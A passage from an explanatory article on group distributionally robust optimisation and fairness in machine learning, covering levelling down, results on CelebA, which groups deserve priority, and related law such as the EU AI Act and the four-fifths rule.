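½(1 − √ρ) · a + ½(1 + √ρ) · b

Take the two models from the earlier example of waste, both with an error of 40 per cent for the minority. A lower score is better:

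| Radius ρ | Weight on the better-off group | Score with errors of 5% and 40% | Score with errors of 40% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

At ρ = 1 the objective matches that of group DRO, and the models tie. With a larger radius, the model that levels down gets the better score. Jung and colleagues apply this penalty separately to each set of examples that share a correct answer. They chose it to equalize accuracy, and report a better trade-off between accuracy and equality than the methods they compared it with. Diana and colleagues use only non-negative weights, so their method cannot reward mistakes in this way.

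The evidence from computer vision is also mainly about equality. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested fairness methods on 13 attributes in the CelebA photographs, with men and women as the groups. On average over the attributes, every existing method they compared lowered the network's accuracy for both groups. The methods included oversampling, adversarial training and penalties for unequal rates, but not group DRO.

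Their explanation also accounts for group DRO's failure under the usual settings. Once a network fits all its training images, a constraint on its training errors has nothing to correct. A method can still narrow the gap between groups on new images by making the network less accurate overall, because a classifier that guesses at random has the same error rates for every group.

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its worst group's error, the quantity that group DRO minimises. They raised worst-group accuracy by generating synthetic training photographs, either for all groups or, in an adaptive version, for whichever group was currently worst off on held-out images. The table gives overall and worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over 32 attributes:

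| Groups and training images | No synthetic images | Synthetic images for all | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, 10,000 | 89.4 / 85.7 | 89.6 / 85.9 | 89.6 / 85.9 |
| Four groups, 10,000 | 85.7 / 62.2 | 85.2 / 63.5 | 84.9 / 64.4 |
| Four groups, 160,000 | 87.4 / 61.7 | 87.3 / 61.8 | 85.8 / 68.1 |

With men and women as the groups, there was no trade-off, though the gains were tiny. With four groups that combine gender with the correct answer, as in Sagawa and colleagues' tests, worst-group accuracy rose by 6.3 points on the larger training set while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points, so the trade-off did benefit the worst group.

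Group DRO can still leave some people worse off and nobody better off. In the test on predicting deaths in hospital, it raised younger patients' losses without lowering any other group's. Plain group DRO also raised the worst language's error in half of the speech settings. A defender of maximin would reject those models, since the worst-off gained nothing from them. But a developer who assumes that robust training helps the worst group, and reports only the gap between groups, could miss these failures.

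### Whose error should count

Robust training can protect people who share nothing except a value beyond a cut-off or a high loss. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) defends comparing error rates only across protected or socially salient groups, because some artificial group would otherwise always have a different rate. If every conceivable group counted, maximin would rank all imperfect models equally, because the people each model gets wrong would form a group with 100 per cent error. Setting a minimum group size can avoid this result, but it gives no moral reason to protect the groups that remain.

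The people with the highest error may not be badly off in any other way. Rawls's worst-off group consists of those with the poorest prospects in life, and Parfit's view gives people more priority the worse off they are in absolute terms. If the covariate in the threshold simulation is income, group DRO raises the error of the bottom 95 per cent to improve predictions for the richest 5 per cent, and neither Rawls nor Parfit offers an argument for doing that.

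On the other hand, a patient with unusual test results can reasonably complain about a wrong diagnosis even if nobody thinks of people with those results as a social group. Training without group labels can also help a disadvantaged group that nobody has recorded, which is the purpose of Hashimoto and colleagues' method. There are also reasons besides fairness to lower the worst-group error. Diana and colleagues apply minimax training to internet connections grouped by protocol, to avoid failing badly on any one kind of traffic.

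*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) criticises earlier work for applying maximin to groups without explaining why groups are the right unit. Under model A in the example above, 45 of the 85 people with a wrong answer belong to the majority, and each may suffer as much as anyone in the minority. The minority has a stronger claim because each of its members faces a 40 per cent risk of a wrong answer, compared with 5 per cent for everyone else. That claim depends on how finely one divides the population. If half the minority had an error rate of 75 per cent and the other half 5 per cent, the second half would have no more claim to priority than the majority.

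An error rate also combines mistakes that do different amounts of harm. In cancer screening, a missed case is usually much worse than a false alarm. In the comparison on 13 attributes, Zietlow and colleagues' method raised accuracy for the worse-off group but found a smaller share of positive cases. In screening, that result could leave the group worse off.

### Protected attributes and the law

A model trained with group DRO can work without group labels after training. Diana and colleagues consider this important in credit and insurance, where they write that using protected attributes as inputs is illegal. But the attribute still affects which model a lender uses, so a lender that leaves it out of the inputs may still have treated people differently because of race or sex.

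The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must safeguard the data. A provider that wants to use ethnic labels for group DRO would therefore have to show that training without them could not correct the bias.

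The four-fifths rule, a well-known US test of unequal treatment in hiring that *Fair Without Leveling Down* cites, compares selection rates, not error rates. Each group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. If a model recommends 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another, the ratio is 60 per cent and the model fails, even if its error rates are equal. Lowering the worst group's error therefore does not ensure that a model passes. In an April 2025 executive order, the president told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that appear neutral but affect groups unequally, though the order did not repeal the statutes behind those rules.

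Courts have also ruled on levelling down. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court let Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. Mittelstadt and colleagues (2023) found that US courts had repeatedly accepted levelling down as a remedy for unequal treatment. They describe its position in EU law as more complex, because EU law puts more weight on giving people real opportunities than on treating everyone the same.
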